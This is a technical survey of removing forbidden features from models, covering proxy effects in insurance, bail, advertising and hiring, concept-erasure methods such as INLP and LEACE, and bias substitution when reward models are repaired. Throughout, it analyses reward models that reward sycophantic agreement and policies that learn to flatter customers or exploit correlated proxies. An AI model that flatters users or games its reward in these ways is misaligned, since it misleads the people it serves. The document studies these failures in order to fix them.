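The borrowed weight is a × d, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If d is zero, the permitted features do not predict the forbidden one. Agreement fails this condition because it changes the wording of the reply, which is also why it fails the causal condition from Kilbertus and colleagues.

If a is zero, the forbidden feature adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the permitted ones. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example with two permitted features, X₁ and X₂, whose correlations with a protected trait are 0.1 and 0.9. Expected claims depend only on X₁, so the insurer charges a premium of X₁ whether or not its model includes the trait. Leaving the trait out works here even though X₂ nearly reveals it.

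The resulting price still fails all three standard tests of group fairness that Lindholm and colleagues consider. One of them requires the price to be independent of the trait. An insurer with these customers could pass this test only by charging everyone the same price. A competitor could keep using X₁ if its customers showed no correlation between X₁ and the trait.

Both factors are small in Yang and Dobbie's study, which used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict missed court dates. With the other inputs held fixed, being Black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk. Dropping race from the fit changed the other weights only slightly. For example, a drunk-driving charge then lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4.

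Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black defendants made up 63.6% of those released when the model used race, 69.5% when it left race out, and 70.4% with Pope and Sydnor's method. Leaving race out accounted for 5.9 points of the 6.8-point increase. They estimate that the remaining 0.9 points correspond to about 3,500 more Black defendants released over the period. The data cover only defendants whom judges had released, so the weights might differ for those who were detained.

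This is good evidence that leaving a feature out can work. However, it comes from a linear model with eleven fairly coarse inputs, such as age and the number of past convictions. A reward model that takes the full text of a reply as input has far more information from which it could infer the omitted feature.

### Advertising, insurance and hiring

Facebook tried this approach on a much larger system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over housing ads, Facebook agreed in 2019 to use a modified tool for housing, credit and job ads. The new tool, Special Ad Audiences, left out age, gender, zip code and several other profile fields.

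Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They built lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varied the share of men, gave the same lists to both tools and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences. With a list of women only, the ad's audience was 96.1% female through the old tool and 91.2% female through the new one. With a list of men only, it was over 99% male through the old tool and over 95% male through the new one. Results for age were similar.

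Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated how many North Carolina voters of each race the audiences contained. The new tool's audience based on Black voters included 62.3% of a large sample of Black voters and 12.3% of a similar sample of white voters. The old tool's audience included 61.0% and 16.0%, respectively. Most members of these audiences did not appear in the voter records, and the researchers call the racial results suggestive, not conclusive.

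The gender test shows that the remaining data predicted gender very well. It is weaker evidence that the tool gave any feature extra weight for standing in for gender, because everyone on the list was a woman, and any tool that found similar people would find mostly women. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, the researchers acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using a list of about 11,000 Facebook employees. The new tool's audience for a job ad was 88% male, compared to 54% for an audience based on random Americans. This test does not show how much of the skew came from gender itself and how much from interests or occupations that Facebook's employees share.

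Facebook's ad delivery system added skews of its own. Researchers showed different job ads to the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. An ad for supermarket jobs reached 72% women, while one for AI jobs reached 66% men. Removing a feature from one part of a system does not prevent another part from bringing it back. Likewise, a policy can bring back a feature that was removed from the reward it was trained on.

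European insurers had to stop using sex as a feature when setting premiums. In the Test-Achats case of March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, effective December 2012. Motor insurers had used sex partly because young men tend to have more expensive accidents. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow features that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, insurers may use engine size even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

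The European rule therefore bans insurers from using sex directly but allows them to use factors associated with it. It is less clear how much of the weight on engine size may come from its correlation with sex. If men still pay more on average than women for motor insurance under the ruling, that alone doesn't show that insurers use proxies, because differences in cars and mileage could also explain the gap. A rise in the weight on engine size when insurers dropped sex from their models would be better evidence, if the underlying claims had not changed.

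Evidence from hiring shows that leaving out information can also create a new harm. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Supporters often present them as a way to help Black men, who are disproportionately likely to have a record. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant's race, signalled by his name, and whether he had a record.

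When employers asked about criminal records, they called white applicants back slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. After a ban on asking, the gap became more than four times as large, according to the University of Michigan's *Starr and Agan find that ‘ban the box’ laws may increase employment discrimination*. Omitted-variable bias would produce this result if employers care about records and use race to guess who has one. The experiment measured callbacks, not employers' reasoning, so it cannot prove that they were guessing this way. It also covered only young men and the first stage of hiring.

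The ban may still have helped people with records, according to the University of Michigan's *‘Ban the Box’ leads to increase in employer racial discrimination*. It hurt Black men without records, because employers could no longer tell them apart from Black men with records. In the support example, leaving agreement out penalizes curt replies that do not endorse the customer. Raters marked a reply down by 0.2 for being one standard deviation less warm than average. The refitted reward marks it down by 0.5, even if the reply is as agreeable as the others, because curt replies tend to be less agreeable.

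In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr suggest pairing ban-the-box laws with stronger enforcement against racial discrimination or with incentives to hire people with criminal records, such as larger tax credits. The incentives would address the reason employers want to know about applicants' records. The equivalent for a reward model is to change what the raters reward.

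### When the ratings reward the forbidden outcome

The calculations above treat the weight of 0.2 on warmth as legitimate because the raters valued warmth for its own sake. That reasoning fails if the ratings themselves measure the forbidden outcome. Suppose the company replaces its raters with customers' thumbs-up clicks, and customers click whenever a reply makes them feel endorsed. A reward fitted to the clicks predicts how endorsed a customer will feel. A reward fitted without agreement still predicts that feeling as well as the remaining features allow. Better features make the problem worse, because the reward predicts the forbidden outcome more accurately.

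Pope and Sydnor's method does not solve this problem. Let S be how far a reply stays silent about the customer's mistake, and suppose that the clicks follow

0.8A + 0.6S,

where A and S are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. The company fits the reward with agreement included and then deletes agreement, leaving 0.6S. This reward makes no direct use of agreement. S has the same weight whether or not the fit includes agreement, so none of it is borrowed, and the reward has no association with agreement either. It meets all three targets, yet it trains the assistant to leave out the one fact the customer needs. The company could forbid S as well, but then nothing would be left, because these ratings contain no information about anything except feeling endorsed.

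Discrimination researchers face the same difficulty when past discrimination has shaped the outcome they are trying to predict. A standard fairness test allows groups to receive different predictions if their recorded outcomes differ. Yeom and colleagues note that using this test may then perpetuate the discrimination. Yang and Dobbie give the example of rearrest, which depends on whom the police choose to arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

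Their second correction is partly aimed at this problem. They fit the model only to white defendants, whose records may be less distorted by biased policing, and then apply it to everyone. This changes the weights considerably in the New York data, where ten extra years of age lower the predicted risk of missing court by 1.2 points instead of 2.6.

The support company could try something similar by fitting its reward only to prompts where the customer has not stated a belief. Raters cannot reward endorsement when there is no claim to endorse, but other ways of pleasing the customer could still earn high ratings. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained were less accurate on such prompts too, so raters who favour warmth may still be favouring less accurate answers. The reward model would also have no training data on replies to mistaken customers, which is where the company needs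 it most.

Real ratings probably mix the two cases. Some of the 0.2 that raters give to warmth may come from a reasonable preference for courtesy, and some from the pleasure of being told what they want to hear. A regression on those ratings cannot separate the two unless the company has some other measure of reply quality.

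## Erasing a concept from the reward model's internal representation

A neural reward model has no agreement column to delete, so concept erasure edits its hidden state, the numbers from which it computes the score. The edit changes these numbers as little as possible while ensuring that nobody can read the concept from them. In principle this also deals with proxies, because the edit must remove anything in the hidden state that predicts agreement.

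### Removing one direction after another

Researchers first tried erasing concepts from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) used the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction, then removed the component of neutral words along it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies that found such removal incomplete. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that methods like Bolukbasi's only covered up the bias, which remained throughout the embeddings. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied adversarial training, in which one network is trained to extract a demographic trait and another is trained to produce representations that prevent this. Even when the trait seemed well hidden, a newly trained classifier of the same design as the first network could often extract it.

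Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that a concept like gender occupies many directions, most of which nobody would think to list. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions from data:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation.
2. Remove the part of the representation that the classifier uses, so that its output becomes the same for every input.
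3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

A linear classifier identified the gender of strongly gendered words from their embeddings 100% of the time before the procedure, 54.4% after 10 rounds, and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "mother" minus "father", reduced accuracy only to 80.7%. But a small neural network trained on the embeddings after 35 rounds of the procedure still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

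Erasing a concept lowers accuracy more when the concept is correlated with what the model is supposed to judge. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the sentiment of tweets, and varied how closely sentiment was correlated with whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When the two were unrelated, erasing dialect lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss came from the classifier no longer using dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment, which the designers intended.

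Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed, in theory and in experiments, that INLP also damages useful parts of a representation that are unrelated to the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes one remedy, Mean Projection, which removes only the direction between the two groups' average embeddings. Mean Projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embeddings less.

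### The exact condition, and the smallest edit that meets it

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when each of its components has zero covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, such as agreeing and correcting, this means the two groups of replies have the same average hidden state.

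The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over the agreeing replies equals its output at their average hidden state, and likewise for the correcting replies. With any convex loss, such as squared error, replacing a group's varied outputs with their average can't increase the loss. If the two groups have the same average hidden state, this replacement gives every reply the same output, so the predictor does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor can beat the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

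Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the smallest. Let h be the hidden state, μ its average, Σ its covariance matrix, and c the list of covariances between each number in h and the concept. For a single concept, and when Σ is invertible, the formula comes to

h′ = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The expression cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) is the best linear estimate of how far the concept lies above or below its average. LEACE computes this estimate for each reply and subtracts the part of each number in the hidden state that the estimate predicts. Among linear edits that guard the concept, this one has the smallest average squared change. For concepts with three or more values, LEACE removes several directions at once. To hide 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early language model, it removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and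 a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h′. On the replies used to fit the erasure, none of those numbers covaries with agreement, so the score doesn't either, whatever weights the last layer has. The developers therefore meet the no-association target on those replies without knowing how the reward model was using agreement.

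### Two numbers from the support assistant

Suppose the support company's reward model represents correctness (C), agreement (A) and warmth (W) with one number each, and its last layer has learned the raters' formula, C + 0.5A + 0.2W. Erasing agreement does not change C, because correctness is uncorrelated with agreement.

A and W have covariances of 1 and 0.6 with agreement, and the best linear guess of agreement is A. LEACE therefore subtracts A from the agreement number and 0.6A from the warmth number, which leaves (0, W − 0.6A). The last layer turns this into C + 0.2W − 0.12A. The company reached the same reward earlier by also penalising agreement.

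INLP removes A in its first round. Warmth still predicts agreement, so the second round removes W too. The continuous-concept version of Mean Projection removes the component along (1, 0.6). This again leaves W − 0.6A, but now it appears in both numbers, multiplied by −0.44 in the agreement number and by 0.74 in the warmth number. Since the last layer gives the agreement number a weight of 0.5, the reward ends up slightly penalising warmth.

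| Method | What survives of (A, W) | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Nothing | C | 0.41 |
| Mean Projection | (W − 0.6A) × (−0.44, 0.74) | C − 0.07W + 0.04A | 0.43 |
| LEACE | (0, W − 0.6A) | C + 0.2W − 0.12A | 0.38 |

All three rewards have zero covariance with agreement. The error is again the average squared difference from the raters' scores. Refitting the last layer after Mean Projection would produce the same reward as LEACE, because both methods preserve the same information.

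If the properties are normally distributed, zero covariance keeps average agreement at its reference level however small β is. But in the sycophancy case, LEACE gives a worse reward than deleting agreement after the fit, because the term −0.12A also penalises agreeing with a customer who is right.

### What zero covariance leaves open

Real hidden states are not normally distributed, so two groups of responses can have the same average and still differ in other ways. In the earlier audit example, one agreeing response in ten scores far above every correction, and the other nine score slightly below. The average scores are equal, so the score has zero covariance with agreement. If the hidden state contained only this score, LEACE would change nothing, and the trained policy would still mostly agree.

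An auditor who compared responses in pairs would reach a third conclusion, that the reward disfavours agreement, because the correction beats the agreeing response in 90% of pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can rank one group above the other even when the group averages are equal.

Guardedness also holds only over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a set of biographies may be guarded for gender overall while gender remains readable among, say, the nurses. Belrose and colleagues' results suggest how this can matter. They erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how well a classifier recognised members of each profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% and the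 gap rose again to 0.158, even though gender was still linearly guarded.

The problem is worse for agreement. Suppose half of the customers are mistaken. One reward favours agreeing with customers who are right and correcting those who are wrong, and another does the opposite. Across all replies, both can have zero covariance with agreement, so linear guardedness does not distinguish the ideal reward from the worst possible one. Ravfogel and colleagues guard a concept within each group by training each round's classifier on a single profession, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes a similar constraint within each class of the task. But if every reply either endorses or rejects the customer's claim, guarding agreement separately for customers who are right and those who are mistaken would also remove correctness.

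Ravfogel and colleagues say their method assumes that new data comes from the same distribution. The reward C + 0.2W − 0.12A has zero covariance with agreement because warmth and agreement have a correlation of 0.6. If the correlation rises to 0.9, perhaps because the policy has learned to sound warm by endorsing people, the covariance becomes 0.06 and the reward favours agreement again. If the correlation falls to zero, the covariance becomes −0.12 and the assistant learns to contradict people.

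### Erasing everything

A stricter goal is to make the hidden state independent of the concept, so that even a nonlinear classifier cannot predict the concept from it. Two methods aim for this. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adapts INLP to use neural network classifiers, moving each representation to the classifier's decision boundary. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) trains a network that pushes apart representations with the same concept label while holding the overall volume of the space roughly constant. The aim is to scatter agreeing replies among correcting ones so that no boundary separates them. Without the volume constraint, the two groups could remain separable if the space expanded, and all replies would look alike if it shrank.

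Neither method comes with a proof that the concept is gone. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly guarantee this against every nonlinear reader without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much information could survive if erasure did succeed. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the erased representation, which depends on the concept only through X. Perfect erasure means that Z carries no information about A, written I(Z; A) = 0. Then

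I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. The theorem assumes that representations take finitely many values and that no value occurs both with and without the concept. Under these assumptions perfect erasure is always possible when there are more values than concept labels, although the most informative version may not be.

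A hidden state with eight equally likely values, four for agreeing replies and four for correcting ones, carries three bits. Perfect erasure can keep at most two, by merging each agreeing value with a correcting value. The theorem doesn't account for how useful the lost bit is. If the customer is mistaken and every reply either endorses or corrects the mistake, that bit indicates whether the reply is right. Keeping more than two bits lets some of the concept back in, with at least one bit of leakage for every extra bit kept.

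### Five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of erasure on four recent reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and an older one based on the DeBERTa model. For each bias, they wrote pairs of responses that differed in the biased feature. They averaged the reward model's final hidden state over each side of the pairs and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of the bias. They then removed, or "nulled", the component along that direction from every response's hidden state before the last layer computed the score.

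The operation is Mean Projection, so it guards the feature on the responses that define the direction. But using matched pairs changes that direction. In the support example, pairs that differ in agreement but have equal warmth would give the direction (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.6). Removing this direction would leave C + 0.2W, the same reward the company got by deleting agreement after the fit.

To test for length bias, the researchers used grade-school maths problems to measure how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was short and when it was long. The older model chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was long and 49.5% when it was short. After nulling, the figures were 46.6% and 45.8%, so its higher accuracy on long solutions had apparently come entirely from its preference for length. The recent models had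 the opposite bias, probably because their developers had overcorrected. One from the Allen Institute for AI scored 81.2% on short solutions and 56.2% on long ones. Nulling raised its accuracy on long solutions to 75.5% without lowering its accuracy on short ones. The strongest model improved only from 67.7% to 69.8% on long solutions, which was not statistically significant.

Nulling worked most clearly on uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After nulling, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. The models still preferred the direct version of a correct answer more often on questions they could answer than on questions they couldn't, so nulling didn't simply make them favor hedging.

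A related test shows that erasure can remove something useful. The researchers appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured whether the level each reward model preferred tracked its own accuracy. For one model, nulling the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's preference for confident answers was apparently partly justified. Removing only half of the component left its correlation at 0.35.

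Results for position were mixed. Reward models scored multiple-choice answers differently depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and nulling significantly reduced the differences in three of the five models. Nulling the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers counted a loss of less than 5 points as "no significant harm", which is lenient, since the top five models on the leaderboard are only about that far apart.

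The evidence that the length repair transfers to other text is less clear. On RewardBench 2, nulling cut the older model's correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the Allen Institute model's from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues interpret this increase as undoing the overcorrection they saw on maths problems, but on this benchmark the model already scored longer responses higher before nulling.

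They also had each reward model choose among 64 responses to the same prompt, using directions fitted on other prompts. Nulling reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. A rival method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which adjusts scores for length across all prompts, cut the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 but left the correlation within prompts at 0.12. This shows that a guarantee about the whole dataset need not hold within each prompt, and an auditor who pooled the data would have missed the difference. Of these tests, choosing among candidates is the closest to real training, and researchers have since used it to re-test nulling.

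### Agreement when the user is right

The treatment did little to reduce sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward model preferred the response that agreed with it. On questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, it preferred the response that agreed with a wrong suggestion between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time.

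They then nulled the direction between agreeing and disagreeing responses. The table gives simple averages over four sets of questions. Wrongful agreement covers questions the reward model would have answered correctly on its own, and rightful agreement covers those it would have got wrong, where following a correct suggestion helps.

| Reward model | Wrongful agreement, before → after | Rightful agreement, before → after |
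|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

In every model, rightful agreement fell at least twice as far as wrongful agreement, the behaviour the researchers wanted to remove. In the Allen Institute model, rightful agreement fell by 54 points and wrongful agreement by 2.

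This would be expected from removing a single direction, because the edit takes away credit for agreeing whether or not the user is right. A linear repair can treat the two cases differently only if some direction separates them, and Fein and colleagues found little sign of one. They trained linear classifiers to tell agreement with a correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one, and the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. For length, the AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing one direction lowered it to between 0.51 and 0.77.

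The length classifiers separate long responses from short ones, whereas the sycophancy classifiers separate two kinds of agreement. The low sycophancy figures therefore suggest that the final hidden state has little linearly readable information about whether the user was right, and erasing can't solve that problem. They don't show that agreement itself is hard to read from the hidden state. The test used short factual answers and users who stated their guess outright, so a reward model might separate the two kinds of agreement better, or worse, in longer conversations.

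### Editing features, neurons or the training objective

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove information more selectively in *SteerRM*, using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 500 pairs of responses with and without Markdown formatting, found the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting, and switched them off in the early layers of six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons where the wrong response was better formatted. It fell by 5.1 points where the correct response was better formatted and by 1.0 point where the formatting was the same.

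Sun and colleagues argue that the sparse features are necessary, because a simpler method reduced the reward models' accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That method subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain text from every hidden state at each of the chosen layers. But subtracting the same vector from every hidden state at a layer leaves all the covariances at that layer unchanged, so it isn't erasure. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the projection that Fein and colleagues used.

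The features were also less specific than the main results suggest. When Sun and colleagues took the ten features they had found in one reward model and switched them off in another, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on comparisons where the wrong answer was better formatted. But it fell from 91.9% to 54.2% where the correct answer was better formatted, and overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points. In Tulu, the features evidently also carried information that was useful for judging answers.

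Erasure can also target individual neurons. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five style features, including length and exclamation marks. They fixed these neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values, and accuracy on reward-model benchmarks barely changed. They also used the edited reward models to pick training examples for policies, a step few erasure experiments take. The policies mostly did somewhat better on a test that adjusts for length, but their average answer length changed by less than 3% compared with policies trained on the unedited rewards, while a plain length penalty shortened answers by up to 28%.

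*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds the erasure into the reward model's training. A small neural network is trained to predict the unwanted feature from the hidden states of two competing responses, and the reward model is penalised for making the feature predictable. Because the network is nonlinear, the penalty can also catch nonlinear traces of the feature. However, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. The penalty is only as good as the network that estimates it, and Elazar and Goldberg's results suggest that another network might detect traces this one missed.

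Li and colleagues report success against sycophancy too, but they define it as a prefix, "Yes, you are right," that they inserted into training responses. In one typical setting, where the prefix appeared more often in preferred responses, accuracy on test pairs with a flattering wrong answer rose from 82.6% to 88.6%. A fixed phrase is much easier to remove than the agreement that Fein and colleagues studied, because a response can drop the phrase without changing what it claims.

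### Blocking the concept while the policy learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the model being trained, not on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* describes how Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions associated with misaligned behaviour in a language model. They nulled these directions during fine-tuning to steer the model away from that behaviour.

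Training changes a model's weights to reduce its errors on the examples. If the developers remove a direction from the hidden state during every training step, later layers never receive it, so strengthening it can't reduce the errors. The model has to fit the examples in some other way. Where two explanations fit equally well, such as "be warm" and "tell people they are right", blocking one should push the model towards the other.

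This matches the designers' aim better because it acts on what the policy learns to do, not just on how a reward model scores it. But the projection is linear, and what it blocks depends on which directions the developers find. When Belrose and colleagues proposed using erasure during training, they could not say whether training would lead the model to encode the concept nonlinearly and so bypass the constraint.

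In reinforcement learning there is also an easier way around it. Suppose the support company blocks the policy's agreement direction but keeps the raters' formula as the reward. Replies that endorse the customer still earn 0.5 for each standard deviation of agreement. Whenever the policy produces one, training reinforces whatever else in the hidden state led to it. Warmth is an obvious candidate because its correlation with agreement is 0.6.

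## Penalising one bias and optimising what remains

Blocking agreement inside the policy does little good if the reward still favours it. More commonly, developers correct the reward by estimating how much a bias adds to the score and subtracting that amount, usually for one bias at a time, then train as before. Lamparth and colleagues, who studied how the policy responds, use the term "bias substitution" for the outcome in which it shifts to another bias and true quality does not improve.

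### A repair that passes its own audit

To subtract a feature's contribution, developers first have to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues use linear reliance, the weights that a regression produces when it predicts the reward's scores from all the listed features at once. With Φ for the list of features and r for the reward, the weights are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

where both averages run over the audit distribution. In the support example, regressing the raters' formula on correctness, agreement and warmth gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The repair subtracts one feature times its weight:

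M(r) = r − g_A × A.

This leaves the support company with C + 0.2W, the same reward it got by deleting agreement after the fit.

Suppose the company audits the new reward by running the same regression on the same data. Agreement now has a weight of exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, because subtracting 0.5A from any reward's scores lowers the weight on A by 0.5 and affects no other weight. The audit is therefore guaranteed to pass, and it only confirms that the subtraction was done.

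Although the reward has zero reliance on agreement, training on C + 0.2W at β = 1 still raises the policy's average agreement by 0.12 standard deviations, because warm replies tend to agree.

The estimate can also be wrong if the audit data differ from what the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case in which the score depends on length plus length squared, so it falls with length among very short responses and rises with length among longer ones. On audit data centred on the policy's usual length, the regression gives length a weight of 1.0. On responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it gives −1.4. Subtracting a negative weight adds a bonus for length, and by the paper's formulas the trained policy's responses are about 0.7 standard deviations longer than they would be without the repair.

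### Penalising length and getting confidence

Suppose that length and expressed confidence are normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, each with mean 0 and variance 1. They have a correlation of −0.4, since hedging takes words. Optimal training on a linear reward shifts the mean of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Subtracting 0.5 × length from the reward therefore lowers mean length by 0.5/β, and

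change in mean confidence = −0.5 × (−0.4)/β = 0.20/β.

At β = 1, mean confidence rises by 0.20 standard deviations, although the reward has no confidence term. If length also correlates at 0.2 with true quality, because longer responses contain slightly more useful detail, quality falls by 0.10.

Whether this rise is a new bias depends on the reward's weight on length before the penalty. If the weight was 0.5, training had been making responses longer, which lowered confidence by 0.20. The penalty then only returns confidence to the level it would have had if the reward had ignored length. If the weight was zero, the penalty raises confidence 0.20 above that level.

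Lamparth and colleagues describe the penalty as redirecting optimisation pressure from one feature to another. In this small model, the penalty doesn't change the reward's weight on confidence, whereas leaving a feature out of the fit makes the remaining features gain weight. The policy becomes more confident only because confident responses tend to be short.

Real training can add an effect closer to redirection, because many set-ups divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep learning stable. Removing agreement from the raters' formula lowers the standard deviation of the support company's reward from 1.19 to 1.02. After the division, the weights on correctness and warmth are about 16% larger than before the repair, so training pushes the policy harder towards warmth.

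Without that division, scale still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β. A subtraction can even increase the spread of the scores if the features were partly cancelling each other. In one of the paper's examples, the reward's variance rises from 1.25 to 2. Accuracy on reward-model benchmarks can't reveal a change of scale, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

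### Six outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other bias changed. A feature counts as a bias if, on the audit data, it makes no difference to expected quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True quality | Other biases stay put | Another bias moves |
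|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for success, because quality does improve. Overcorrection can happen because the developers subtracted too much of a feature, or because the feature was partly useful. To tell which, the paper recommends repeating the training with fractions of the penalty. If some fraction improves on the original policy, the penalty was too large. If none does, the repair was removing something useful from the reward.

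The classification counts movement in either direction, so a repair that reduces a second bias along with the first is not a clean success. When the support company subtracts agreement, for instance, average warmth at β = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the designers considered warmth a bias, they would presumably welcome this, but the outcome would still be classed as "another bias moves". The classification also does not depend on whether the targeted bias went down in the trained policy. In the example with the misjudged length bonus, quality rises because length is slightly correlated with it, so the outcome is a contaminated success even though the responses got longer.

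### Why no audit score can tell them apart

The impossibility theorem covers any score that developers could compute from an audit. Let Q be the true quality of a response, M(r) the repaired reward and μ the audit distribution. A score B is any function of the joint distribution of (r, M(r), Q, Φ) under μ. Ranking accuracy, win rates and linear reliance are all scores of this kind. The theorem says that for every β there are four reference policies for which

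B is the same in all four cases, for every such B,

while the policies trained on M(r) end in success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. Including Q makes the result stronger, since real auditors do not have access to true quality.

The proof is a small Gaussian example. On the audit data, length, confidence and quality are independent. The learned reward is their sum, and the repair removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. None of this involves the reference policy, so every audit score stays the same when the reference policy changes. But removing length changes mean confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's responses, divided by β. It changes mean quality in the same way, through the correlation between length and quality. The designers can therefore get any of the four outcomes by changing those two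 correlations. With β = 1:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the middle rows, the paper uses a correlation of +0.5 between the two biases, so the second bias falls along with the first. Its example of harmful substitution is therefore a policy with less of both biases. This table reverses the sign, so the second bias rises as the first falls, which is what substitution ordinarily means. The proof works with either sign.

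The theorem assumes that the audit data comes from somewhere other than the reference policy, as is normal for public benchmarks. If developers audit the reference policy's own responses and know β, they can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but add that the estimate becomes unreliable when training concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely gives, because the audit sample contains few of them.

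A second theorem says what is enough. Let π be the policy trained on r and π′ the policy trained on M(r). For each listed bias φⱼ other than the targeted one, measure

Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ] and ΔQ = E_π′[Q] − E_π[Q].

These numbers determine the outcome almost by definition, since the classification consists of exactly these quantities, and the proof takes only a few lines. The result gives developers a practical reason to train or sample from a policy and measure more than the bias they were trying to fix. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. Developers still need some substitute for Q, and a bias missing from their list can grow unnoticed. Because the Δs are averages, they also miss changes that leave the average the same, such as when a policy flatters some users more and others less.

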